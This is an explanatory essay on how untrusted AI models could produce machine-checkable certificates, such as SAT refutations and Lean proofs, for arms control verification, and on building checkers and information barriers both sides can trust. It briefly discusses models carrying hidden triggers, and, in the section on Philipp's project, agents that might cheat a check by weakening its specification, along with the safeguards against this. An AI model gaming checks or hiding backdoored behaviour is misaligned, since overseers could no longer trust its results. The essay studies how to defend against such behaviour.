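# AI-generated certificates for arms control verification and the simple programs that check them

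## Why rival states would want answers they can check

Arms control verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement that limits its weapons. The state being checked, called the host state, usually starts by handing over a declaration, a formal list of its sites, weapons or nuclear materials. Another state or an international agency (here called the inspecting state) then compares the list with what it can see and measure. A declaration is correct if its entries are true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Correctness is much easier to test because inspectors know from the list where to look.

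A large AI model could go through declarations, camera footage, satellite images and sensor readings and reach a conclusion about compliance. The other side would accept the conclusion only if it came with a certificate, which is data that lets someone else check the conclusion with far less work than it took to find. A small program that experts from both states had examined beforehand would check the certificate. No treaty body uses AI-generated certificates today. The parts exist, including computer-checked mathematical proofs, sealed digital records, nuclear material accounts and seismic networks, but they were developed in separate fields, and combining them for this purpose is so far only an idea.

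### Two forms of verification

Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who look to nuclear history for models often confuse two different activities. One takes place inside states, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian and tries to notice in good time if a state diverts enough material for a weapon. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the routine. States report the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. The search for secret facilities is less systematic and depends on tips from national intelligence agencies and the inspectors' own analysis of limited information. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in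 the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The other activity takes place between states that have agreed to limit their arms and want to watch each other. It has no standard form. Under some early treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union simply counted each other's missiles from satellites. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, allowed very intrusive inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but it already has a network of about 300 sensor stations that pick up waves and airborne particles from distant nuclear explosions.

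Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind, and those systems caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted, though a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did worse. The IAEA's earlier rules concentrated on declared facilities, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. The old failures therefore came mostly from incomplete coverage, and better analysis of the declared sites would not have prevented them.

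### What a rival's AI verdict is worth

Verification bodies already use AI in a modest role. The European Commission's research service built a tool for Euratom, the body that safeguards civilian nuclear material in the European Union, to pick out surveillance footage worth reviewing. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that need close manual review at an installation from 700 in six months to 11, and inspectors keep control of the outcome. An advisory group on AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has studied tools that could extend the organisation's capabilities (OPCW, 2026). The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a workshop of January 2025, states that AI can sort open-source information and review footage but cannot replace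 inspectors or "recommend safeguards conclusions".

The Euratom tool works because the people who rely on it also trained and tested it. If the host state had supplied it instead, the 689 events that the tool set aside would be the obvious place to hide a theft of plutonium, and an inspector who looked only at the remaining 11 would miss it.

A large model built by one state could be wrong for three reasons that matter to a rival state. It could make unintended errors, someone could have tampered with it, or its maker could have trained it to favour the maker's interests, perhaps only in rare circumstances. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no one can yet interpret those weights well enough to rule out any of these problems.

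Participants at the IAEA workshop worried about false but plausible answers and about decisions that nobody can fully explain. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a rival state would still need a way to tell an accurate model from one that is accurate except when it matters. Testing on old cases will not do this, because a model with a hidden trigger would pass every test that lacked the trigger.

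A government has about as much reason to trust a bare verdict from a rival's model as a press statement from the ministry that owns the model. Each side could run its own model, and probably will, but when their results differ, diplomats will have to settle the dispute, and each delegation will cite a model that the other has no reason to believe. A jointly built model would still need training data, engineers and chips, and each side would have to rule out sabotage by the other through any of these.

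### Finding an answer and checking it

The way around this relies on the fact that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone asked to show that 8,633 is not a prime number may have to divide it by one prime after another until they reach 89, which divides it exactly. Once they give the factors, 89 and 97, anyone can check them by multiplying. The check works just as well if they guessed the factors or got them from a known liar. With larger numbers, finding the factors soon becomes enormously harder, while multiplying them stays quick.

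In this example, the person looking for factors is the generator, the pair of factors is the certificate, and the multiplication is the checker. In arms control, the generator would usually be a large, very capable but untrusted AI model, and the checker would be a program small enough for both sides to examine.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a small probability that its designers can state. It is easy to make a checker unsound by leaving out a rule. For example, 8,629 is prime, but a checker that only multiplies the proposed factors would accept 1 and 8,629 as evidence that it is not. Requiring both factors to be whole numbers greater than 1 fixes the error. A checker for a treaty will need a much longer list of rules, written with the same care, and a rival's experts and their AI systems will look for gaps in it.

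An inspecting state learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. If the generator outputs 87 and 99 as factors of 8,633, the checker rejects the pair, but that leaves open whether 8,633 can be factored. The generator may also produce no certificate at all. A host state's model is unlikely to produce one showing that its own government cheated, so a sound checker protects the inspecting state from false claims but not from missing ones. A treaty would have to put the burden of proof on the party that wants a claim accepted and specify what happens if no certificate arrives.

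Checking a certificate still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for an accepted certificate's claim to be true. For the factors, this includes only correct arithmetic and accurate copying of the digits. For a treaty, it includes the checker, the computer that runs it, and the cameras and scales that supplied the data. It also includes the specification, the precise statement of what the checker is to check, which the two sides have to agree on before anyone produces a certificate. If a scale is rigged, a flawless proof based on its readings can still reach a false conclusion. But the trusted base no longer includes the large model, so the two governments can limit their arguments to a short program and some instruments, which their experts know how to examine, without having to examine the model's billions of weights.

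### Access that reassures and access that endangers

Certificates might be unnecessary if states that keep their promises let their rivals inspect their facilities, but states seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the access that shows compliance also reveals other things. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

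The model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. A round of secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and everybody can then see the new weapons. If the attempt fails, monitoring catches it with probability τ. The chance that cheating is exposed in that round is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). A deal can hold only if this chance, multiplied by the value the cheater would forfeit, exceeds what the cheater expects to gain. To use invented numbers, if λ is 0.1, inspections that raise τ from 0.2 to 0.9 raise the chance of exposure from 0.28 to 0.91, which makes them look very worthwhile.

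But the same inspections change what each side could expect from a war. They may expose weak points or supply targets, and they may give the inspecting state a reason to break the deal and use what it has learned. A workable agreement therefore has to reveal enough to satisfy the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. Sometimes no degree of openness does both, and the states cannot reach an agreement even if each would gain from one.

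Coe and Vaynman trace this conflict through three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. So the inspections never reassured anyone, and war followed in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own, though the superpowers did agree to inspections where these revealed relatively little.

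Even a few inspections can be more than a state will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checks.

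AI worsens this conflict because, as Daley observes, better analysis improves detection but also lets an observer infer more about everything else from the same material. An inspector in 1990 might have learned little from a logbook that a state could now analyze with a model to infer a base's staffing, its routine and the days when it is weakest. As the inspecting state's models improve, the host state can safely hand over less.

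Certificates that hide the underlying data are attractive because the host state could keep its records at home, run its own generator on them and release only the certificate. A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A state might use one to show that its warheads total fewer than the treaty limit without disclosing how many are at each base. But someone still has to establish that the records match the real warheads, and that takes on-site inspectors or instruments, which again brings verification into conflict with secrecy.

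Specialists disagree about the main obstacle to strong verification. Panda and McKeon hold that politics, domestic and international, has blocked it more than any lack of technique, in which case states might not adopt certificates even if they worked perfectly. Coe and Vaynman reply in effect that the politics is so difficult because the conflict between transparency and security is usually severe, so each side refuses the monitoring that the other side's hawks demand. If they are right, a technique that eased this conflict would also ease some of the political difficulty.

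### Nuclear treaties in late 2026

Such a system would currently have little to verify between the largest powers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United Nations' *As New Strategic Arms-Reduction Treaty Expires, Secretary-General Warns of Grave Moment* notes that the two arsenals have no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. It also doubts that a treaty model built for two superpowers will work for three.

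The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, still binds its 191 member states, and those without nuclear weapons are still obliged not to acquire them. But its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Disagreement about Iran, including over findings that it had broken its safeguards obligations, defeated the last attempts at a compromise. The next conference is due in 2031.

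On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a small change in China's position. Xi Jinping did not repeat its usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. The article also reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly during the year about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. A finding on such a question from either government's own AI would not persuade the other government.

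As Daley warns, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. But Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, while a political opening still looks unlikely.

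## How a certificate is produced and checked

The factors 89 and 97 prove that 8,633 can be written as a product of smaller whole numbers. One example is enough to prove any claim that something exists. To show that a depot once held more missiles than a treaty allows, a generator only has to name the depot and the date, and the checker counts the entries for that day.

A claim that no violation took place covers every depot and every date. A checker can go through a complete record line by line, but gaps in the record make the claim harder to check. Suppose sensors and logs give partial information about 300 silos, and the inspecting state asks whether any arrangement of missiles would fit that information and still break the treaty. Each silo may be full or empty, so each extra silo doubles the number of arrangements. Ten silos have 1,024 arrangements, and 300 have more than there are atoms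 in the observable universe. One forbidden arrangement that fits the data is enough to show that a violation is possible, but to show that none is possible, the generator has to rule out every forbidden arrangement. There are too many to list, so it needs a proof that rules out enormous numbers of them at once.

### Which answers have short certificates

In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a checker can verify quickly, and to coNP if every "no" answer has one. "Quickly" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. The question of whether a forbidden arrangement fits the data is in NP because the arrangement itself serves as the certificate.

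Some questions are in both classes. An analyst might ask whether a state's depots can be split into two groups so that convoys run only between the groups, never within one. If they can, the grouping proves it. Otherwise, some loop of convoy routes passes through an odd number of depots, and anyone who tries to assign the depots on that loop alternately to the two groups will find that it cannot be done.

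Nobody knows whether every question in NP is also in coNP, but most researchers expect that the two classes differ. If they do, then whatever proof language two states agree on, some records will rule out every violation but have no short proof that they do. A more capable AI model would not help, because no short proof would exist. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Whether P contains all of NP is a better-known open problem, called P versus NP. If it does, NP and coNP are the same class.

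The best-studied question in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes it as a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether the switches can be set so that every rule holds. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be translated into this form, as can every question in NP, including the one about the 300 silos.

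Programs called SAT solvers are often very good at such puzzles. A solver that finds a setting that works can output it for anyone to check. But Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that an answer of "unsatisfiable" on its own can't be checked and is sometimes wrong. He found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including the widely used z3. A solver therefore has to supply a refutation, which is a proof that no setting works.

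### A refutation about two silos

Philipp gives a refutation small enough to follow by hand. It uses four rules, called clauses, and only two true-or-false variables, x and y. Let x mean that silo A holds a missile and y that silo B holds one. Suppose a treaty requires both missiles to stay in place until inspectors arrive to destroy them. The first three clauses come from a sensor that covers the whole site and from two entries in the crane log. The fourth is the violation that the inspecting state suspects.

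| Line | Clause | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | At least one silo is full | Site sensor |
| 2 | x or not y | A is full or B is empty | Crane log |
| 3 | not x or y | A is empty or B is full | Crane log |
| 4 | not x or not y | At least one silo is empty | Suspected violation |

The generator has to show that the four lines cannot all be true. Its certificate consists of two further lines, each with a hint that lists earlier lines in the order in which the checker should use them:

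- Line 5: x. Hint: 1, 2.
- Line 6: contradiction. Hint: 5, 3, 4.

To check line 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that silo A is empty. Line 1 can then be true only if B is full. But line 2 is true only if A is full or B is empty, and neither is the case. So A cannot be empty, and the checker adds line 5 to the list of established clauses.

For line 6, it starts from line 5, where A is full. Line 3 then requires B to be full too, but line 4 requires one of the two to be empty, which is a contradiction. If the sensor and the crane log are right, the suspected violation did not happen, and both missiles are where they should be.

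The checker only had to look up the lines listed in the hints and compare a few symbols. If the generator had written "3, 2" as the hint for line 5, the checker would have found line 3 already true with A empty. It could have concluded nothing about B from that line, so it would have rejected the step. The format with hints is called LRAT. An alternative format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so the checker needs more code to find the relevant lines itself.

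With two silos, the checker could have tried all four arrangements, each of which breaks exactly one of the four clauses. With 300 silos, there are too many arrangements to try, but the checker can still check a refutation line by line. A single line such as "silo A holds a missile" rules out half of all the arrangements.

If the sensor and the log contradict each other, lines 1 to 3 lead to a contradiction, and a dishonest or careless generator can use it to "refute" any violation. A treaty should therefore also require an example of an arrangement that fits the records. Here that would be both silos full, which a checker can easily confirm.

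### From certifying algorithms to proof kernels

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence, like the grouping of depots or the odd loop, with each of its answers. SAT solvers now work this way. According to *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024), modern solvers output a formal proof whenever they report that a problem has no solution, and separate software, itself proved correct, checks that proof. Another approach is to verify the solver in advance. *SAT Solver-Prover in Lean 4* presents a small solver whose compiler confirms, before the solver first runs, that its output will always be correct. No one can do that for a large AI model, so each of its answers needs its own certificate.

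George Necula applied the same idea to software from strangers in 1997, under the name proof-carrying code. In his scheme, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, for example that it never touches memory outside its own area. The recipient's checker compares the proof with the program and runs the program only if they match, regardless of who wrote it. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a cryptographic version in which AI agents would have to attach a proof to an action, such as approving an invoice, before anyone accepted it.

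Clauses about switches are a poor language for most mathematics. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean offer a much richer one, in which people can define numbers, surfaces or algorithms and prove theorems about them. They may use any help they like to build a proof, including AI. A small part of the system, the kernel, then checks every step against the rules of logic. A mistake anywhere else can prevent a proof from going through but cannot make a false one pass, provided the kernel itself is sound. (Kernels have had bugs too: Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits one in Lean that its developers have since fixed.)

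Users can also leave gaps on purpose. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that a Lean user who does not yet have a proof can write "sorry" in its place and carry on, and everything built on it is then conditional on the missing proof. This is convenient for mathematicians but would be unacceptable in a treaty. Lean has a command that lists every assumption a theorem depends on, so these gaps are easy to detect. For the main results of *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper, the command lists only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A treaty's checker could reject any certificate that depends on assumptions beyond those three.

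### What generators can now produce

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for almost anyone to produce, because people had to write out every step. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, with several years of funding, to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Anthropic's Claude completed the whole project in eleven days, with about 14 million lines of Lean. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that this proof has about 17 million lines and that a machine has checked all of them.

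Proofs written for human readers now take more work to check than proofs written for programs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave ten of them to five AI systems in October. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. But the answers were in ordinary mathematical prose, so thirty experts had to meet for two days to grade them. Every answer from one of the systems contained major errors that only a careful reader would have found. If arms control proofs were checked this way, half of the readers would work for the other side.

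A proof in Lean avoids this. When OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, it included a Lean version that had taken GPT-6 Astra a further 17 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls this the most important part of the release, because anyone can run the check without trusting the company.

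A treaty record is a different kind of object from a theory of fluids, and in most respects a simpler one. A closer parallel is *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), an algebra project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code and ordinary scripts generated tables of certificate data for the kernel to re-check. Much of the work on a large treaty record would probably be similar.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

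One of the 2026 results concerns the gap between finding and checking. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that any method for 3-SAT, the puzzle with three switches per rule, needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches, where c is a fixed number greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, better methods might lower c, but never to zero. The evidence was long experience. After more than fifty years of effort, Beame (2024) still told students in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that the best algorithms for SAT barely improved on trying everything.

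On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation, found by its AI and checked in Lean. The new algorithm is subexponential, meaning that the exponent shrinks towards zero as a share of n, the number of switches, as the puzzles grow. This still falls far short of proving P = NP. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would also be subexponential, but for 10,000 switches it would need 2^100 steps, which no computer could carry out. Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP both remain open questions.

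The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the version of the algorithm achieving the main theorem's bound does better than exhaustive search only above 2^131071 variables and clauses. That threshold is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2^266.

The result matters less for certificates than one might expect, because a sound checker does not depend on certificates being hard to find. The two lines about silos A and B would still be a valid refutation if someone discovered a fast method for SAT, and generators could use that method to produce more certificates. The result does affect arguments that a rival cannot find something in time, such as a way around a digital seal. Designers can no longer base those arguments on ETH and will have to use other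 assumptions.

Impagliazzo called the first version of the machine-generated proof that OpenAI sent "completely unreadable", according to 许, and the outside experts rewrote it before publication. A working group was to produce a proof that people can fully follow, which mathematicians want so that they can understand the result. A treaty body mainly needs to know whether a claim is true, so it could in principle act on a proof that nobody has read, though it is unclear whether a foreign minister would do so in a crisis.

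### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

OpenAI's other major result of that day was a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. It came with a Lean version and 1,147 pages of ordinary text. The company gave the material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians chaired by David Gross. In early November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to release the Lean proof first and withhold the text for longer.

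After Lean had accepted the proof, five experts were still comparing the formal definitions and problem statement with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, according to a statement by Douglas and colleagues on 3 November. Lean cannot make this comparison. If someone defines "Yang–Mills theory" too loosely, the kernel can accept a valid proof about something else.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The members also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier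 work behind the construction, another problem that no proof checker can detect.

The ETH refutation has a milder case of the same mismatch. Szeider found that the Lean theorem states the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it also refutes ETH. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would have assumed that it had checked the stronger bound.

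In both cases the gap was small, and nobody had an interest in hiding it. A host state that had helped to draft a loose rule would have reason to keep quiet about it and let its model prove compliance with the rule as written. People therefore need to examine the statement with particular care, which they can do separately from the proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) kept its final theorem statements in separate files so that reviewers could judge what Lean was to prove without reading through the agents' work. When a statement shared by several parts of the project needed correcting, the team recorded the change and reopened every review it affected. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) divided the work in the same way, and its human reviewers caught errors in the formal statements.

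Arms control negotiators have one advantage over the committee, which had to decide what a proof established after it was finished, under pressure from colleagues who wanted to see it. Negotiators have to agree on the specification beforehand anyway, and they could use that time to test it on invented cases.

### Inexact claims and very long proofs

A formal certificate covers only an exactly stated claim about data fixed beforehand. The refutation for silos A and B does not show whether the record omits a silo C or whether somebody forged the crane log. It also no longer holds if the host state corrects the entry behind line 3, although additional sensor readings could not invalidate it. Many treaty terms have no exact definition. No one can prove in Lean that a laboratory's work is "for peaceful purposes" until both governments agree on which facts would make it so, and they may not want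 to.

Even an exact claim about fixed data can have an unmanageably long proof. The mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether one can colour all whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle the question in 2016. They found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824, and its certificate is a list of colours that fits into a kilobyte. Their proof that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 took up 200 terabytes. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) describes it as the longest computer proof at the time. Similarly, proving that a treaty record rules out any violation could easily take far more data than proving that it allows one. Cryptographic methods can greatly reduce the checker's work, but the generator still has to do the full computation.

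Sometimes a true statement has no certificate short enough to write down because the proof language is too weak. For example, 301 missiles clearly cannot fit into 300 silos if each silo holds only one. But mathematicians have known since 1985 that proofs of this grow exponentially with the number of silos if they use only steps like those in the silo example. For 300 silos, the proof would be too long for any generator to write down. Adding a rule for counting to the language makes a short proof possible. The two governments would therefore want to include such a rule, but every rule they add makes the checker longer, and their experts have to examine all of it.

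## Building a checker both sides can examine

A checker is easiest to examine when the certificate contains nothing secret, because each state can then write its own checker and run it at home on a computer of its choice. If the check needs data that the host state will not release, the program has to run where the data is kept, usually in one of the host's buildings, on a device that both sides rely on. Weapons laboratories have worked on such devices for more than thirty years, mostly to confirm that an object in a closed container is a nuclear warhead.

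### Two demands on one device

The host state needs certification, which establishes that the device leaks nothing about the warhead. The inspecting state needs authentication, which establishes that the device reports what it really measured. Either is fairly simple to achieve alone, according to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. But anyone who examines a device in private can also alter it, so each side wants to be the last to examine it privately.

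In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz reduces both demands to one test: the device must do what the two sides agreed and nothing else. Inspectors will soon notice a missing function, but an extra one is much harder to find because they don't know what would trigger it.

New START gave the host most of the control over inspection equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could then spend eight hours partly dismantling it, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. The inspectors' own checks did little more than confirm that a neutron detector responded to a test source. Both governments could accept this because they used the detectors mainly to show that certain objects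 were not nuclear. A treaty that counted warheads directly would need much stricter checks, and Vavrek and colleagues call authentication an open problem.

MacArthur and colleagues propose using random selection to settle the dispute over which side examines the device last. The two sides design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors then randomly pick one copy to use in the inspection and another to take home and take apart. A host that altered any of the copies would risk the inspectors taking an altered one home and finding the change.

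In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the inspecting state supplies n copies and the host destroys all but two in testing. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or one in 45 for ten copies. This is the chance that, if two copies are altered, they are the two that survive. A single altered copy would survive with probability 2/n, or one in five for ten copies, and one may be enough to leak a secret.

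### A device that shows only pass or fail

An information barrier is a measuring system that records the radiation from a secret object, analyses it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". It hides the warhead's design from the inspectors, but it also hides everything they would need to judge whether the device works. *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) quotes a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

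Some information barriers test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, which is a stored measurement of a reference warhead. Inspectors might choose that warhead themselves from a deployed missile.

The prototypes tended to become more complex. One American system had four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine them, and its successor ran Windows XP. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser complains that people add a feature here and there until no one fully understands the device. American officials once certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

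### A warhead detector built on an Apple IIe

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) used the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

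Kütt and Glaser had two reasons for trusting the 6502. A processor this weak leaves very little room for hidden functions, and nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist. The second reason applies only to old chips. A manufacturer still produces the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish a chip's age or compare its circuit with the known design under an X-ray microscope. Kütt and Glaser left both tasks for future work.

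Their device is an Apple IIe with two added circuit boards and a standard gamma-ray detector. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. The program sorts the pulses into 256 energy channels and stops after 262,144 of them, which would take two or three minutes in a typical inspection. To line up the energy scale, it looks for a known peak from thorium in welding rods placed around the detector. It then merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares the count M in each bin with the template's count T:

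χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bins.

Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one bin. A measurement of 10,100 adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the sum, about as much as chance alone would add. A measurement of 10,500 adds 25. The object passes if the sum is below a threshold the two sides have agreed on. The program takes about 4,000 bytes.

In the test, a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium beside it stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times. A threshold of 100, which they chose arbitrarily, separated the totals for the two groups.

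Warheads are harder to check because real ones of the same type differ in age and manufacture. The threshold has to allow for this variation, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) applied the comparison to 100 measurements of a 4.5 kg plutonium ball. All of them passed with a threshold of 30, which a genuine item should exceed about once in a thousand measurements. The method therefore recognises a real plutonium object reliably, but these measurements did not test it against a serious forgery. Glaser and colleagues still concluded that nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier.

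Kowitt and colleagues think that old computers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because inspectors still have to authenticate the stored software. Their own device uses about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no software. Each part is large enough to X-ray or cut open. A neutron beam passes through the object, and the circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows. A row of lights displays the total. The raw signal, which could reveal the design, passes through only 15 of the parts.

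In a laboratory test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a difference of six standard deviations. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested it on plutonium or realistic shapes, and they have no procedure for confirming that the parts are genuine. Anyone who wants to measure something else has to adjust or rebuild the circuit.

### Software that does no more and no less

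Checking a refutation requires a programmable computer, not just a circuit that counts neutrons, so the two states also need assurance about the program. Formal methods can provide it by proving mathematically that the program meets its specification. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes one way to use them in the UK–Norway Initiative, in which a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons developed an information barrier together.

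*Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software & Firmware* (Peterson, 2024) describes a project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to find proof tools that arms control could use. The team surveyed existing tools and tried some of them on sample code for radiation detectors. In general, the quicker a method is to apply, the less confidence it gives, and the strongest methods may take too much work to be practical.

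A proof about the source code also covers only one stage in producing a device. Brotz proposes that inspectors trace the device from its agreed requirements to the source code, then to the compiled program, and separately to the finished circuit. At each stage, they compare the new product with the one they already trust. Until they have a trusted copy of the compiled program, they have to judge whether two different descriptions have the same functions, which leaves some doubt. For many of these comparisons, Brotz found only research tools or none. Once inspectors have a trusted copy of the program, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit.

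In a design from Sandia National Laboratories, the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspecting state supplies the program that runs on it (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*). Each side also brings its own unit for displaying the result. The host therefore has less reason to fear a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors know what the program computes.

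*A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from another Sandia team that replaces most of the special hardware with cryptography. The prototype, which the team tested on a mock object, records the measurement in encrypted form. Inspectors can evaluate it later, wherever they like, without seeing the host's data. This also permits more complicated calculations than a small sealed device could perform, but both sides still have to trust the equipment that takes and encrypts the measurement.

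### Checkers written by untrusted AI agents

The balance between effort and confidence that Peterson describes has changed since 2024, because AI can now write the proofs. In the project Philipp published in November 2026, AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote several certificate checkers and all the proofs about them. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human read the code or the proofs. Philipp assumed that any agent might make mistakes or cheat to get a passing result, and that any solver might be wrong.

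For each certificate format, agents first wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that a checker that met it would be sound. Isabelle generated a slow reference checker from the specification. Other agents then wrote a fast checker in the programming language Rust and proved it correct with a separate tool, Verus. Nearly every format therefore has two checkers with different code, and their proofs depend on different tools.

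After review, Philipp froze each specification, and the system blocked the agents writing the code from changing it. Otherwise an agent could have passed by weakening the claim until it was meaningless. An agent that found a specification unworkable could only report the problem with evidence. Agents' reports on their own work did not count, and a separate agent repeated every test from a clean start. Each checker also comes with a manifest of everything that must still be trusted, such as compilers and the code that reads files.

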